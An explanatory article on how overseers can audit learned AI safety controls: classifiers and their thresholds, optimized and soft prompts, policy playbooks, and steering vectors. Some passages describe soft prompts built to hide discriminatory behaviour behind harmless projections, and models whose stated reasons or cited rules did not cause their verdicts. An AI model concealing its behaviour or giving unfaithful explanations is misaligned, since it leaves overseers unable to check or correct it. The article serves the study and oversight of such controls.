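# Auditing AI safety controls that were learned rather than written

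## What a learned safety control is, and what an overseer needs to know about it

Companies that run AI systems add safety controls to them. One control may stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, and another may catch messages that try to trick the system into ignoring its instructions. People wrote some of these controls as rules. Others are learned controls, whose behaviour nobody wrote down. It came from optimization, an automatic process that tries many settings, scores each against examples and keeps whatever scores best.

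An overseer is anyone who has to check a control without having built it, such as a regulator, an outside auditor, or a company's own risk department. Overseers usually start by asking for the rules and reading them. A learned control may have no written rules, or it may have a text whose effect on the system is hard to predict from reading it.

### Language models and the numbers inside them

Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, a word or part of a word at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such a model learns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. It consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In *Understanding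 AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into how these models work, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

A prompt is the text that goes into a model. It usually includes both what the user typed and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the service. As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every word and adds it to what the earlier layers produced. These numbers are called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, the activations are new for every text.

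Some ideas seem to correspond to directions in the activations. Researchers can make such an idea show up more in the model's output by adding a certain fixed list of numbers to the activations, and they can roughly measure how strongly the idea is present by taking a suitable weighted sum of the activations. Several safety controls rely on the general form of this claim, called the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues count among the field's unproven assumptions.

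A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A safety classifier labels a request or an answer as acceptable or not. It typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the text if the score is at or above a threshold and lets it pass otherwise.

### Three kinds of learned control

| Control | What the artifact consists of | What produced it | What a person sees on opening it |
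|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized prompt | Instructions to a language model, in words (or, in a soft prompt, in numbers that take the place of words) | An automatic search that proposes wordings and scores them on labelled examples | Ordinary sentences; for a soft prompt, rows of numbers |
| Steering vector | A fixed list of numbers to add to a model's activations | A comparison of the model's activations on harmful and on harmless prompts | A column of numbers with no names attached |
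| Classifier weights | Weights and a constant: one weight per activation in a linear probe, billions in a classifier that is itself a language model | Training on examples that carry the labels "harmful" or "harmless" | Numbers, and somewhere a threshold |

The controls act at different moments. *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), a tutorial from the computational linguistics conference ACL, places steering vectors while the model is producing its answer and safety classifiers afterward. Classifiers can also screen the request before the model answers, and a prompt can turn a general-purpose language model into such a filter. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) search for such prompts automatically in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*.

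In practice developers combine them. According to the ACL tutorial, most steering methods use a small classifier to check whether a prompt looks unsafe, and add the vector only if it does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, screens every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go on to a stage that uses more compute and combines a probe with a separate classifier to make the decision.

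### One rule and three numbers

Suppose a filter's only rule is to block every message that contains the word "ricin". The filter is poor because it blocks a student who asks what ricin is and lets through a poisoner who misspells it. But anyone who opens the file can see the policy, predict how it will treat a new message, and object to it.

Now take a logistic classifier, about the simplest learned control there is. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 1 if the message has some feature and 0 if it does not. Training has fixed three numbers: the weights 1.2 and −0.7, and a constant, called the bias, of −0.4. The classifier computes z = 1.2x₁ − 0.7x₂ − 0.4 and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the input (1, 0), z is 0.8 and the score is 0.69. At a threshold of 0.5 the system blocks the message; at 0.7 it lets the same message pass.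 The full set of cases is short enough to write out:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.40 | pass | pass | pass |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | pass | pass | pass |
| (1, 0) | 0.69 | block | block | pass |
| (1, 1) | 0.52 | block | pass | pass |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter blocks whenever the first feature is present. At 0.6, it blocks only when the first feature is present without the second. At 0.7, it blocks nothing. The weights and bias are the same in all three cases, so whoever sets the threshold chooses the policy, and a person who studied the weights and bias without knowing the threshold could not tell which policy was in force.

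In a case this small, an overseer can recover the policy by trying every input, but twenty yes-or-no features already allow more than a million combinations. The probes that Cunningham and colleagues describe start from the same formula, but their inputs are activations, which can have any value and have no names. An overseer can therefore see every number in such a probe but can't read a policy from them.

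### Readable rules go wrong too

Software now exists that applies written policies directly, which may seem a reason for overseers to insist on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a policy in ordinary language and a text to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. In March 2026 the company followed it with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), a set of ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for that model.

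A policy worth having, however, is seldom as precise as a keyword rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models by asking five language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. The models disagreed in more than half of the cases for 20 of the principles, and in over 85 per cent for the principle that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". One dissenter out of five counted as disagreement, so these figures may overstate the split. Even so, any overseer could read and approve these principles, yet their wording did not settle which responses complied. Instructions on how to interpret a principle, such as narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed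 principles, though for some of them only a few of the twelve instructions tried helped.

A clear rule can also be misapplied. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on content moderation, warns that small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can change a model's decisions on the same content. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that a moderation policy is only one layer in a stack of prompts, and that the model developer's instructions take priority over it. The community that wrote the policy may never see the other layers.

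OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its own gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons directly from a written policy. So a control that nobody can read sometimes carries out a written policy better than a model given the policy. Readability has some value, but comparing controls requires looking at what each one does to actual messages.

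### Two ways to be wrong

The missed-attack rate is the share of harmful inputs that a control lets through, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, because a control can bring the first to zero by blocking everything and the second to zero by blocking nothing.

False refusals harm people in ways that are easy to overlook. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks "What is suicide?", a question that a filter checking only prompts would block. Checking the model's answer as well could let that question through, but this check caused new false refusals of harmless requests that used violent words about fiction or sport.

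With the weights fixed, raising the threshold can lower the false refusal rate but never raise it, and can raise the missed-attack rate but never lower it. Engineers call the pair of rates at a given threshold the operating point, and often state it using the true-positive rate, which is 1 minus the missed-attack rate. Developers treat the operating point as adjustable for each use. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which deals with AI agents that must either act or ask a human first, offers one guard model at three settings, "autonomous", "balanced" and "conservative", which differ only in threshold. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which describes a detector for models that handle images and text, sets the threshold at 0.4 to favour fewer false refusals and notes that another value may suit other deployments.

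A threshold sets a policy even when it is a default that nobody deliberately chose. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, common practice is to leave the threshold at 0.5. Two of the three safeguards it compared did best at around 0.1, on a measure that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

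Cunningham and colleagues instead started from the refusal rate they could tolerate. In their early experiments, they set thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Their final system flagged 0.05 per cent of live traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier generation. These figures include justified refusals, so the share of traffic refused by mistake can be no higher. They don't measure missed attacks, and to find those the company had to pay people to try to break the system.

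### Where people's intentions get in

People made decisions throughout the process that produced a learned control's weights, even though nobody wrote the weights directly. An overseer can find the human purpose behind the control in five places.

The earliest is the written policy. Many learned controls are derived from one. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, learned from artificial examples based on a constitution about weapons. But a traditional safety classifier, in OpenAI's words, "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the policy from what the examples marked unsafe have in common.

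So the labelled examples matter a great deal. *Case as Judge* describes how a company usually turns its policy into guidelines for annotators, whose labels become the training data. Annotators interpret the policy each time they settle a borderline case, and the classifier has to extrapolate to any kind of case that nobody thought to include. Steering vectors depend on the same sort of judgement, since somebody has to sort the prompts into harmful and harmless.

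An overseer also needs to know the objective, which is the quantity that the optimization is meant to maximize or minimize. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 messages in a million are harmful. A filter that misses 5 per cent of them and wrongly refuses 0.1 per cent of the rest makes about 1,005 errors, whereas having no filter results in only 100. Maximizing accuracy on such traffic would therefore favour switching the filter off. Jawad and colleagues avoid this by fixing a limit on the missed-attack rate and then searching for the prompt that lets through as many harmless messages as possible within that limit. A person has to choose the limit, and in doing so decides how much harm to accept for the sake of convenience.

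Optimization also tends to yield several candidates of about equal quality, and the choice among them can matter a great deal to individuals. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that predict credit, income and re-arrest. Editing a model's parameters could reverse the decision on any one chosen person, with a single exception across four datasets, while keeping the model's overall error within 1 per cent of the original's. Training many plausible models and keeping the convenient one had smaller effects but is much harder to detect. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that models of equal performance can classify the same content differently, which makes it difficult to enforce a consistent moderation policy.

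Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less cause for concern. The similarly accurate models in their study of prison inmates agreed with one another far more than the theoretical worst case would suggest. The two results are compatible because Chou and colleagues searched for a model that would give a particular answer, while Singh and Castillo measured how much models differ without such a search. How concerned an overseer should be therefore depends largely on whether the developer had a reason to search for a model that gives a particular answer.

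The threshold comes last, and it is the easiest of the five to change once people have stopped checking, because changing it requires no new training.

### Inspecting, approving, holding to account

Oversight of such a control involves three separate tasks, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

Inspecting a control means finding out what it consists of and how it turns an input into a decision. This requires access to the whole artifact, including its threshold, and to the model whose activations it uses, as well as a method for relating the artifact's numbers to behaviour. Barez and colleagues explain that testing from the outside cannot replace inspection, because two models may behave identically while one relies on a sound feature and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. They also acknowledge that accounts of a model's internals are often incomplete,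 and that locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

Approving a control means deciding, before it goes into use, that it is good enough for a stated purpose. An overseer doesn't need to understand every weight to do this, but does need evidence of both error rates on inputs like those the control will meet, and a prior decision about what rates are tolerable. The overseer also needs to know how the developer arrived at this candidate. Chou and colleagues set out what an auditor could detect at each level of access. With only documentation and test queries, an auditor can detect neither edited parameters nor a self-serving choice among models. An auditor with the training data and code can detect the edits, but detecting the choice also requires a search plan that the developer filed before starting the search.

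An audit can confirm that a company followed its own procedure without showing that its safety controls work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of leading developers' safety commitments, makes this point about G42, which promises internal audits of compliance with its policy. The review also found internal audit almost entirely missing from the developers' frameworks.

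Accountability begins after a failure or a complaint about a wrong refusal. It requires a person or organization that must answer for what happened, and a way for the affected person to demand that answer. Neumann and colleagues argue that language models cannot take responsibility for their decisions, and conclude that in moderation they should only assist people, whose decisions others can contest or appeal. Whether or not one accepts that limit, accountability depends on records of who made each of the five decisions. If the small classifier above had gone into service with a threshold of 0.7, it would have blocked nothing. The annotators and the engineer who trained the weights might have done their work well. The fault would lie with whoever chose the threshold, but nobody could establish that without a record of the choice.

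## Learned prompts, and how much reading them reveals

A person who reads an optimized prompt may wrongly predict what it will make a model do, even if the prompt is in good English. Optimized prompts look like the easiest learned controls to oversee because most of them are text, but some consist only of numbers, and others are words in an order that no person would write.

### Soft prompts

A language model looks up each word, or part of a word, in a table and computes with the list of numbers stored there, called an embedding. A soft prompt is a series of such lists, from a handful to a few dozen, that the system places in front of the user's text. These lists don't come from the table, so they need not match the embedding of any word.

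To train a soft prompt, a developer freezes the model's weights so that only the prompt can change, then sets the prompt's starting values at random or copies them from the embeddings of an ordinary sentence. The model processes some labelled examples with the soft prompt in front of each. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and an algorithm shifts each number in the soft prompt in the direction that should reduce the loss. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, repeated this step 2,000 times, with eight examples at a time.

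The obvious way to read a learned soft prompt is to project it, which means replacing each list of numbers with the word whose embedding is closest. A common measure of closeness is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. In an invented language with two words, "refuse" at (1, 0) and "answer" at (0, 1), a soft prompt containing (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.9 against "refuse" and 0.2 against "answer", so it projects to "refuse". The point (0.6, 0.5) and infinitely many others also project to "refuse". The model computes with the numbers, not the word, so it may treat these points quite differently.

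Khashabi and colleagues tested how much the projection could differ from the behaviour. They added a term to the loss that penalized a soft prompt for differing from the embeddings of a text they had chosen in advance. They used five classification tasks and 62 texts, some of which were instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences. On four of the tasks, the projection overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94 per cent, while accuracy was at most 2 per cent lower than with a soft prompt trained without this penalty. One soft prompt for sorting news articles by topic reached 89 per cent accuracy but projected to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, for rating film reviews, projected to a line of computer code. Soft prompts that projected to a true description of the task did no better than the rest.

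The researchers warned that a company could sell a soft prompt for ranking job applicants, show customers a harmless projection, and conceal that the prompt discriminates against a minority. They deliberately produced the mismatch between prompt and projection, using GPT-2 models, which are tiny by current standards. But the mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. On one task, the largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost 0.2 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 1.2 per cent for the smallest.

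Projections can also mislead when nobody intends them to. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) took three human-written safety prompts and optimized each as a soft prompt for eight models. The training moved a model's activations for harmful requests along its refusal direction, which is the direction associated with declining a request, and moved those for harmless requests the opposite way. In the most detailed comparison, which used the official safety prompt of Meta's Llama 2, average compliance with a set of harmful instructions fell from 10.3 to 1.4 per cent, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 7.1 to 2.0 per cent. Yet when the researchers projected the 24 optimized prompts back to the nearest words, 18 were identical to the originals and the other six differed only slightly.

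### Better readings of soft prompts

Researchers have since looked for readings that depend on how the model uses a soft prompt. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) gives three ways to judge whether a reading is faithful: the words' embeddings should be close to the soft prompt, the model should produce similar output with either, or it should do the task about equally well with either. Only the last two test the model's behaviour, and the waywardness result shows why closeness alone is weak evidence that a reading is faithful. The paper also argues that soft prompts will stay unreadable unless training explicitly rewards readability.

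Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had the model describe its own soft prompt. They ran the soft prompt through the model and copied the activations at one layer. They then pasted these into a second run, whose text was a few task descriptions followed by blank placeholders, and let the model continue. For sentiment, subjectivity and news classification, this often produced accurate descriptions that named every label.

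Ramati and colleagues also trained soft prompts on a well-known collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Certain words in that collection happen to go with certain answers, which its creators did not intend, and a model can exploit this instead of reasoning. When these words appeared in the elicited descriptions, the model's predictions leaned towards the corresponding answer. For an overseer, this is the most useful result in this line of work, because the descriptions revealed a shortcut as well as the intended task. The result is a correlation, however, because the researchers did not edit a description, turn it back into a soft prompt and check that the behaviour changed. The descriptions were also better for soft prompts that performed well, so the method is weakest on a control that works badly.

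Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate copy of the model as a translator, using thousands of soft prompts, each paired with a description of the task it had learned. On new classification tasks, the translations contained 80 per cent of the correct labels on average, while Ramati and colleagues' method recovered none. But the translations kept only 32 per cent of the soft prompts' performance on average when used as ordinary prompts. The translator also added extra words. For a soft prompt that sorted news into four topics, it listed all four and then "contracts, agreements, deals, real, estate, area".

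Nobody knows the true description of what a soft prompt has learned, so Kongsomjit and colleagues used the official description of the task instead. This would be a further difficulty for a safety audit, because the training rewarded the translator for naming a soft prompt's purpose but not for reporting defects. If a soft prompt for blocking weapons requests had also learned to block anything in Arabic, the ideal translation by this standard would still be "block weapons requests".

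A translation that scores well may also owe little to the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts for models that find objects in images. With the soft prompt active, the model wrote descriptions of the objects, and a summary of these became an ordinary prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, while the same procedure without any soft prompt scored 12.2. Nearly all of the result therefore came from asking the model to describe the objects, and a reviewer who saw only the 12.5 would have given the translation far too much credit.

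### How an optimizer writes text

Many developers avoid the problem by searching for prompts made of words. The methods that produce fluent text use one language model to rewrite the instructions of another. GEPA, an optimizer from 2025, is a well-known example. Applied to a filter that starts with the instruction "Block requests for help with making poisons", the loop would go roughly like this:

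1. The filter judges a batch of labelled messages. It blocks a student who asks how ricin affects cells, and passes a message that asks for "r1cin" instructions.
2. The optimizer gives a second language model the prompt, the messages and the mistakes, and asks it what went wrong.
3. The second model writes a critique and a new prompt, perhaps adding "Allow questions about how a poison acts on the body" and "Treat deliberate misspellings as the word they stand for".
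4. The optimizer scores the new prompt on labelled messages and keeps it if it does well enough.
5. The loop repeats from one of the surviving prompts until the budget runs out.

GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts, not only the current best, so a prompt that handles a few unusual messages well can be kept and improved. Jawad and colleagues' search for filter prompts adds a statistical guarantee on the missed-attack rate.

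Every sentence in the final prompt is there because the whole prompt scored well. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, point out that such optimizers give each candidate a single overall score, and that rewriting the whole prompt in each round can damage instructions that were already working. A sentence in the final prompt may therefore do nothing, or do harm that another sentence offsets, and a reader can't tell which from the score.

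### Prompts that work and make no sense

Another kind of search swaps individual words or word fragments, guided by the model's own calculations of which swap would help. It often ends in gibberish. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used it to find substitutes for 100 ordinary prompts. They had a model write 100 answers to each ordinary prompt, then searched for another prompt that made those same answers as likely as possible. To measure how closely the substitute matched, they used a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

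d = average over the answers of [log P(answer | original prompt) − log P(answer | substitute)]

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer after a prompt. The divergence is zero if each answer has the same probability after both prompts, and it grows as those probabilities differ more.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. The researchers also showed GPT-4 the same 100 answers and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. It wrote "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which is fluent but has a divergence of 19.4. GPT-4's prompt omits the number two, which the garbled prompt keeps as "két", the Hungarian for "two". When the search started from GPT-4's suggestion, its result was closer to the original prompt than the suggestion was in 92 per cent of cases. Many of the garbled prompts also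 worked on other companies' models. With Google's Gemini Pro, 75 of the 100 got the top rating for answering the original request.

Adding a penalty for unreadable text did not help. The more fluent prompts were further from the original than the unrestricted ones in 70 per cent of comparisons. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the gibberish comes from how researchers pose the problem, because the search has many solutions and the usual objective does not favour readable ones. They instead work out which prompts are plausible given the answer, and report prompts that are both effective and readable. Unreadable prompts may therefore be more a result of the search method than a requirement for good performance.

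Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied how models process garbled prompts produced by optimization. These prompts used words that are rare in the training data. A simple classifier could distinguish them from ordinary prompts using a small part of the model's activations, even though both kinds of prompt produced similar outputs. An overseer may therefore be able to detect garbled prompts automatically, but detecting a prompt doesn't explain what it does.

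The same study measured each word's influence by deleting the word and seeing how much the output changed. In both garbled and ordinary prompts, deleting a punctuation mark often had the largest effect. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", deleting the full stop had about twice the effect of deleting "Tom". The models were small, and it is unusual for a model to continue a prompt that ends without a full stop. Still, people can't reliably tell from reading a prompt which parts affect the output most, and deleting words is a way to check.

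### What a reviewer learns from fluent text

A reviewer who reads a fluent prompt knows what instructions the model receives but can't be sure how the model will respond to them. When Zheng and colleagues tried one short, hand-written safety prompt on eight models, it cut Orca 2's compliance with harmful requests from 54 to 3 per cent, but cut that of Mistral's first instruction-following model only from 65 to 55 per cent. A reviewer who approved the prompt for one of these models would have learned little about how well it worked on the other.

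*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that extracts security rules from a company's design documents and turns them into a prompt for a filter, with examples of allowed and forbidden messages. Security engineers then approve the prompt, reject it or ask for changes. For a personnel application, the filter classified 73 per cent of inputs correctly with GPT-4o running the prompt, and 40 per cent with the much smaller Gemma-1B. With only 100 test inputs, each figure could be off by nine or ten points, but the gap between them is 33 points.

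The readable rules were also incomplete. The best rule-extracting model found 53.3 per cent of the rules on the security engineers' reference list for the personnel application, and 19.4 per cent for an application used by a security team. The engineers still deployed both filters after minimal changes. Perhaps the reference lists were stricter than the job required, or the reviewers did not notice what was missing. The second explanation is easy to believe, because reviewers can spot a bad rule by reading it but need their own list to notice that one is missing.

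### A rule list with a record for each rule

Badhe and Tiwari's system, LEDGER, makes the text easier to review by splitting it into numbered rules and keeping a record for each. The organization's written policy and the weights of the model that applies it stay fixed. A language model acting as an optimizer writes a separate "playbook" of about ten rules, using 240 to 480 labelled examples.

The system first runs the model on the examples with only the policy, then sorts the results into errors and correct verdicts. The optimizer writes rules to fix the errors, each with a condition under which it does not apply. Within every section of the policy, the model must check exceptions before violations. In a hate speech policy, for example, a rule that allows reclaimed slurs among friends comes before the rule against slurs. Without this order, a rule written to catch one kind of message tends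 to overturn correct verdicts on others that share its keywords.

The model then judges the examples again and names the rule it applied to each. For each rule, LEDGER counts the errors the rule fixed, the correct verdicts it kept, the correct verdicts it broke, and the errors that remained. The change in accuracy from the whole playbook is the number fixed minus the number broken, divided by the number of examples. LEDGER locks a rule against further editing if at least 80 per cent of its verdicts are correct, at least 80 per cent of the verdicts it changed between right and wrong became right, it fixed more than it broke, and it did not add to false alarms about protected groups. The optimizer rewrites most of the other rules and removes those that go unused or do net harm.

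For HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal, four of the ten rules had these records:

| Rule, in brief | Fixed | Kept correct | Broke | Still wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing for emphasis, with nobody attacked, is normal | 19 | 23 | 3 | 2 | Locked |
| Harsh grievances about a group, without incitement, are offensive and not hateful | 16 | 14 | 8 | 25 | To repair |
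| Severe slurs used with malice are hateful | 3 | 93 | 2 | 19 | To repair |
| Dehumanizing a group or inciting violence against it is hateful | 0 | 49 | 0 | 18 | To repair |

Only the rule about swearing met the test for locking. The rule about grievances was wrong more often than right, but it stayed because it fixed twice as many verdicts as it broke. An overseer could look at that row and ask whether the organization wants the rule, which isn't possible with a list of classifier weights. The counts come from the same posts that shaped the rules, so they probably overstate how well the rules work.

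The playbooks raised macro-F1 on new examples in all three of Badhe and Tiwari's tests. For each class, F1 combines the share of its members that the model identifies with the share of the model's labels for that class that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores across classes.

| Test | Macro-F1, policy alone | Macro-F1, with playbook | Subgroup false positives, policy alone | Subgroup false positives, with playbook |
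|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 58.9 | 68.4 | 40.9% | 16.8% |
| Social Bias Frames (posts with implied prejudice) | 69.5 | 73.7 | 7.4% | 18.5% |
| Unfair terms in consumer contracts | 74.9 | 86.0 | 19.2% | 9.8% |

The gains range from 4.2 to 11.1 points. For the two sets of posts, a subgroup false positive is a non-hateful post that mentions a protected group and is labelled "hateful". In the contracts test, the subgroups are topics such as liability. The subgroup false positive rate fell most on HateXplain, by 24.1 percentage points, with wrongly labelled posts dropping from 56 to 23 out of 137.

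On Social Bias Frames the rate more than doubled, from two to five of only 27 relevant posts, so chance may explain the rise. But the method also permits such a result. Badhe and Tiwari set its scoring formula to deduct nothing until the subgroup rate rises by more than 10 percentage points. This tolerance does not appear in the playbook, so nobody would find it by reading the rules.

The choice of optimizer also mattered. Given only the policy, the model labelled as hateful 60.9 per cent of the non-hateful HateXplain posts that mentioned Africans. That rate fell to 34.8 per cent with a playbook written by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but stayed at 60.9 per cent with one written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both playbooks raised overall accuracy, so an overseer would need the error rates for each group to choose between them.

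### A written policy applied at the moment of decision

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, needs no playbook, because it reads the written policy again with each message. Changes to the policy take effect immediately, without retraining. However, the way the model interprets the policy is learned. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding labels that matched the judgements of human experts.

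OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two sizes of the model with others:

| Model | All policies judged correctly | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
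| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores for judging all policies correctly are low partly because the model gets several policies at once and scores only if it is right about every one. With five policies and 86 per cent accuracy on each, a model whose errors were independent would pass 47 per cent of the time. The comparison between the top and bottom rows is more informative. Both models received the same policies, and the extra training raised the score by nearly 14 points. Someone reviewing only the policy text would have seen no difference between the two.

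OpenAI suggests trained classifiers for more complex risks, because with enough good examples they can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on everything. In OpenAI's own systems, for subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner examines only that. If a classifier misses a message, no model applies the policy to it. An overseer who reads the policy and finds it sound has therefore checked only the second stage of the system, since the classifiers in the first stage have no readable policy.

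Readability does not always reduce accuracy, though. On HateXplain, LEDGER's playbook of ten rules roughly matched classifiers trained on the whole collection and built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. In *RePolicy* (August 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to judge the actions of AI agents by picking the relevant policies from a library, reading them, and giving a reason and a verdict. Its average F1 for unsafe behaviour over six tests was 88.2, against 79.7 for the best specialized safeguard and 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the six tests contained only unsafe behaviour, so it could not measure false alarms. A variant without policy selection still reached 85.8, which suggests that most of the accuracy came from training and only a little from choosing the right policy.

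### Whether the stated reason produced the decision

LEDGER's model cites a rule, gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, and RePolicy names its policies and gives a rationale. These explanations may not show an overseer why the model decided as it did, because a language model can generate a plausible reason that played no part in its verdict.

Badhe and Tiwari state that their rule citations are self-reported and do not prove what caused a verdict. Their figures allow a rough check. With the policy alone, the model was right about 301 of the 500 test posts from HateXplain, and 264 of those verdicts stayed correct with the playbook. With the playbook, the model cited a rule for 498 posts. So for at least 262 posts, it cited a rule for a verdict it had also reached without the playbook, though the rule may have guided it the second time.

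The rule about dehumanizing a group is the clearest case. The model cited it for 67 training posts, but the rule didn't change whether the verdict was correct on any of them. The frozen policy already classed dehumanizing speech as hateful. If a user appealed such a verdict and persuaded the company to delete the rule, the post would probably stay down. Lenders who must give specific reasons for refusing credit face a similar problem.

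There is also evidence supporting the citations as a group. When Badhe and Tiwari edited or removed a rule, the verdicts that changed were mainly those that had cited it. The citations are therefore useful for predicting which verdicts a revision will affect, though this result doesn't show that any single citation is accurate.

OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could teach it to write what its trainers want to see. But nothing keeps the reasoning accurate either. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret. A developer who reads the reasoning to find out why a post was blocked may find a rule that isn't in the policy.

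RePolicy's training went further in rewarding the steps towards a verdict. After learning from worked examples, the model was rewarded for a valid format, for retrieving the right policy and for a correct verdict. No reward depended on whether the rationale was true, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, so a response with a false rationale could still earn the full reward. The retrieval reward was also lenient, because the model could retrieve up to five policies and succeed if the right one was among them. During training, this success rate rose from about 94.4 to 98.5 per cent, but the average number of policies retrieved also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2, which may explain some of the improvement. The model rarely retrieved planted decoys, so it was not choosing at random, but a record that lists three policies does not show which one decided the case.

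An overseer with access to the system can test a stated reason by changing the text it relies on and running the same message again. The overseer would remove the cited rule from a playbook, or delete or reverse the relevant clause in a policy supplied at the moment of decision. The verdict depended on that text only if it changes, and even then the effect may be indirect, because removing an exception can send a message on to a later rule that it would never have reached. Repeating the test on a random sample of decisions would give the share whose stated reason made a difference, which a company could report beside its missed-attack and false-refusal rates.

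## Steering vectors, and how to test what they do

A steering vector is a list of numbers, often thousands, that developers add to a model's activations. They usually give the vector a name, such as "refusal" or "honesty", which is the only part a person can understand by reading it. Tests have found vectors whose effects differ from what their names suggest, or are even the opposite.

### How developers build and apply a vector

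The most widely used method is contrastive activation addition. A developer collects multiple-choice questions about a trait, each with one answer that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. The model reads every question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, so the two texts differ by a single letter. The developer records the activations at that letter in one layer of the model, subtracts one set from the other, and averages the differences:

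v = average over the questions of [h(question, answer with the trait) − h(question, opposite answer)]

Here h stands for the activations and v is the steering vector. The subtraction should cancel whatever the two texts have in common and leave the trait. When the model is in use, the system replaces the activations h in that layer with

h + m·v

where m is a number that sets the strength. A positive m is meant to strengthen the trait and a negative m to weaken it. If m is too far from zero in either direction, the text becomes incoherent.

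As an example in two dimensions, suppose a developer computes a vector for "self-awareness" from two questions. For the first, the activations are (0.2, 1.4) with the trait and (0.7, 0.4) without it, a difference of (−0.5, 1.0). For the second, they are (0.6, 1.2) and (0.7, 0.3), a difference of (−0.1, 0.9). The vector is the average of the two differences, v = (−0.3, 0.95).

Researchers find the refusal direction with the same kind of subtraction. They average a model's activations at the end of harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless requests. They repeat this in several layers and keep the direction that best controls whether the model refuses. Adding that direction to the model's activations makes it refuse more, so a company could use it as a safety control.

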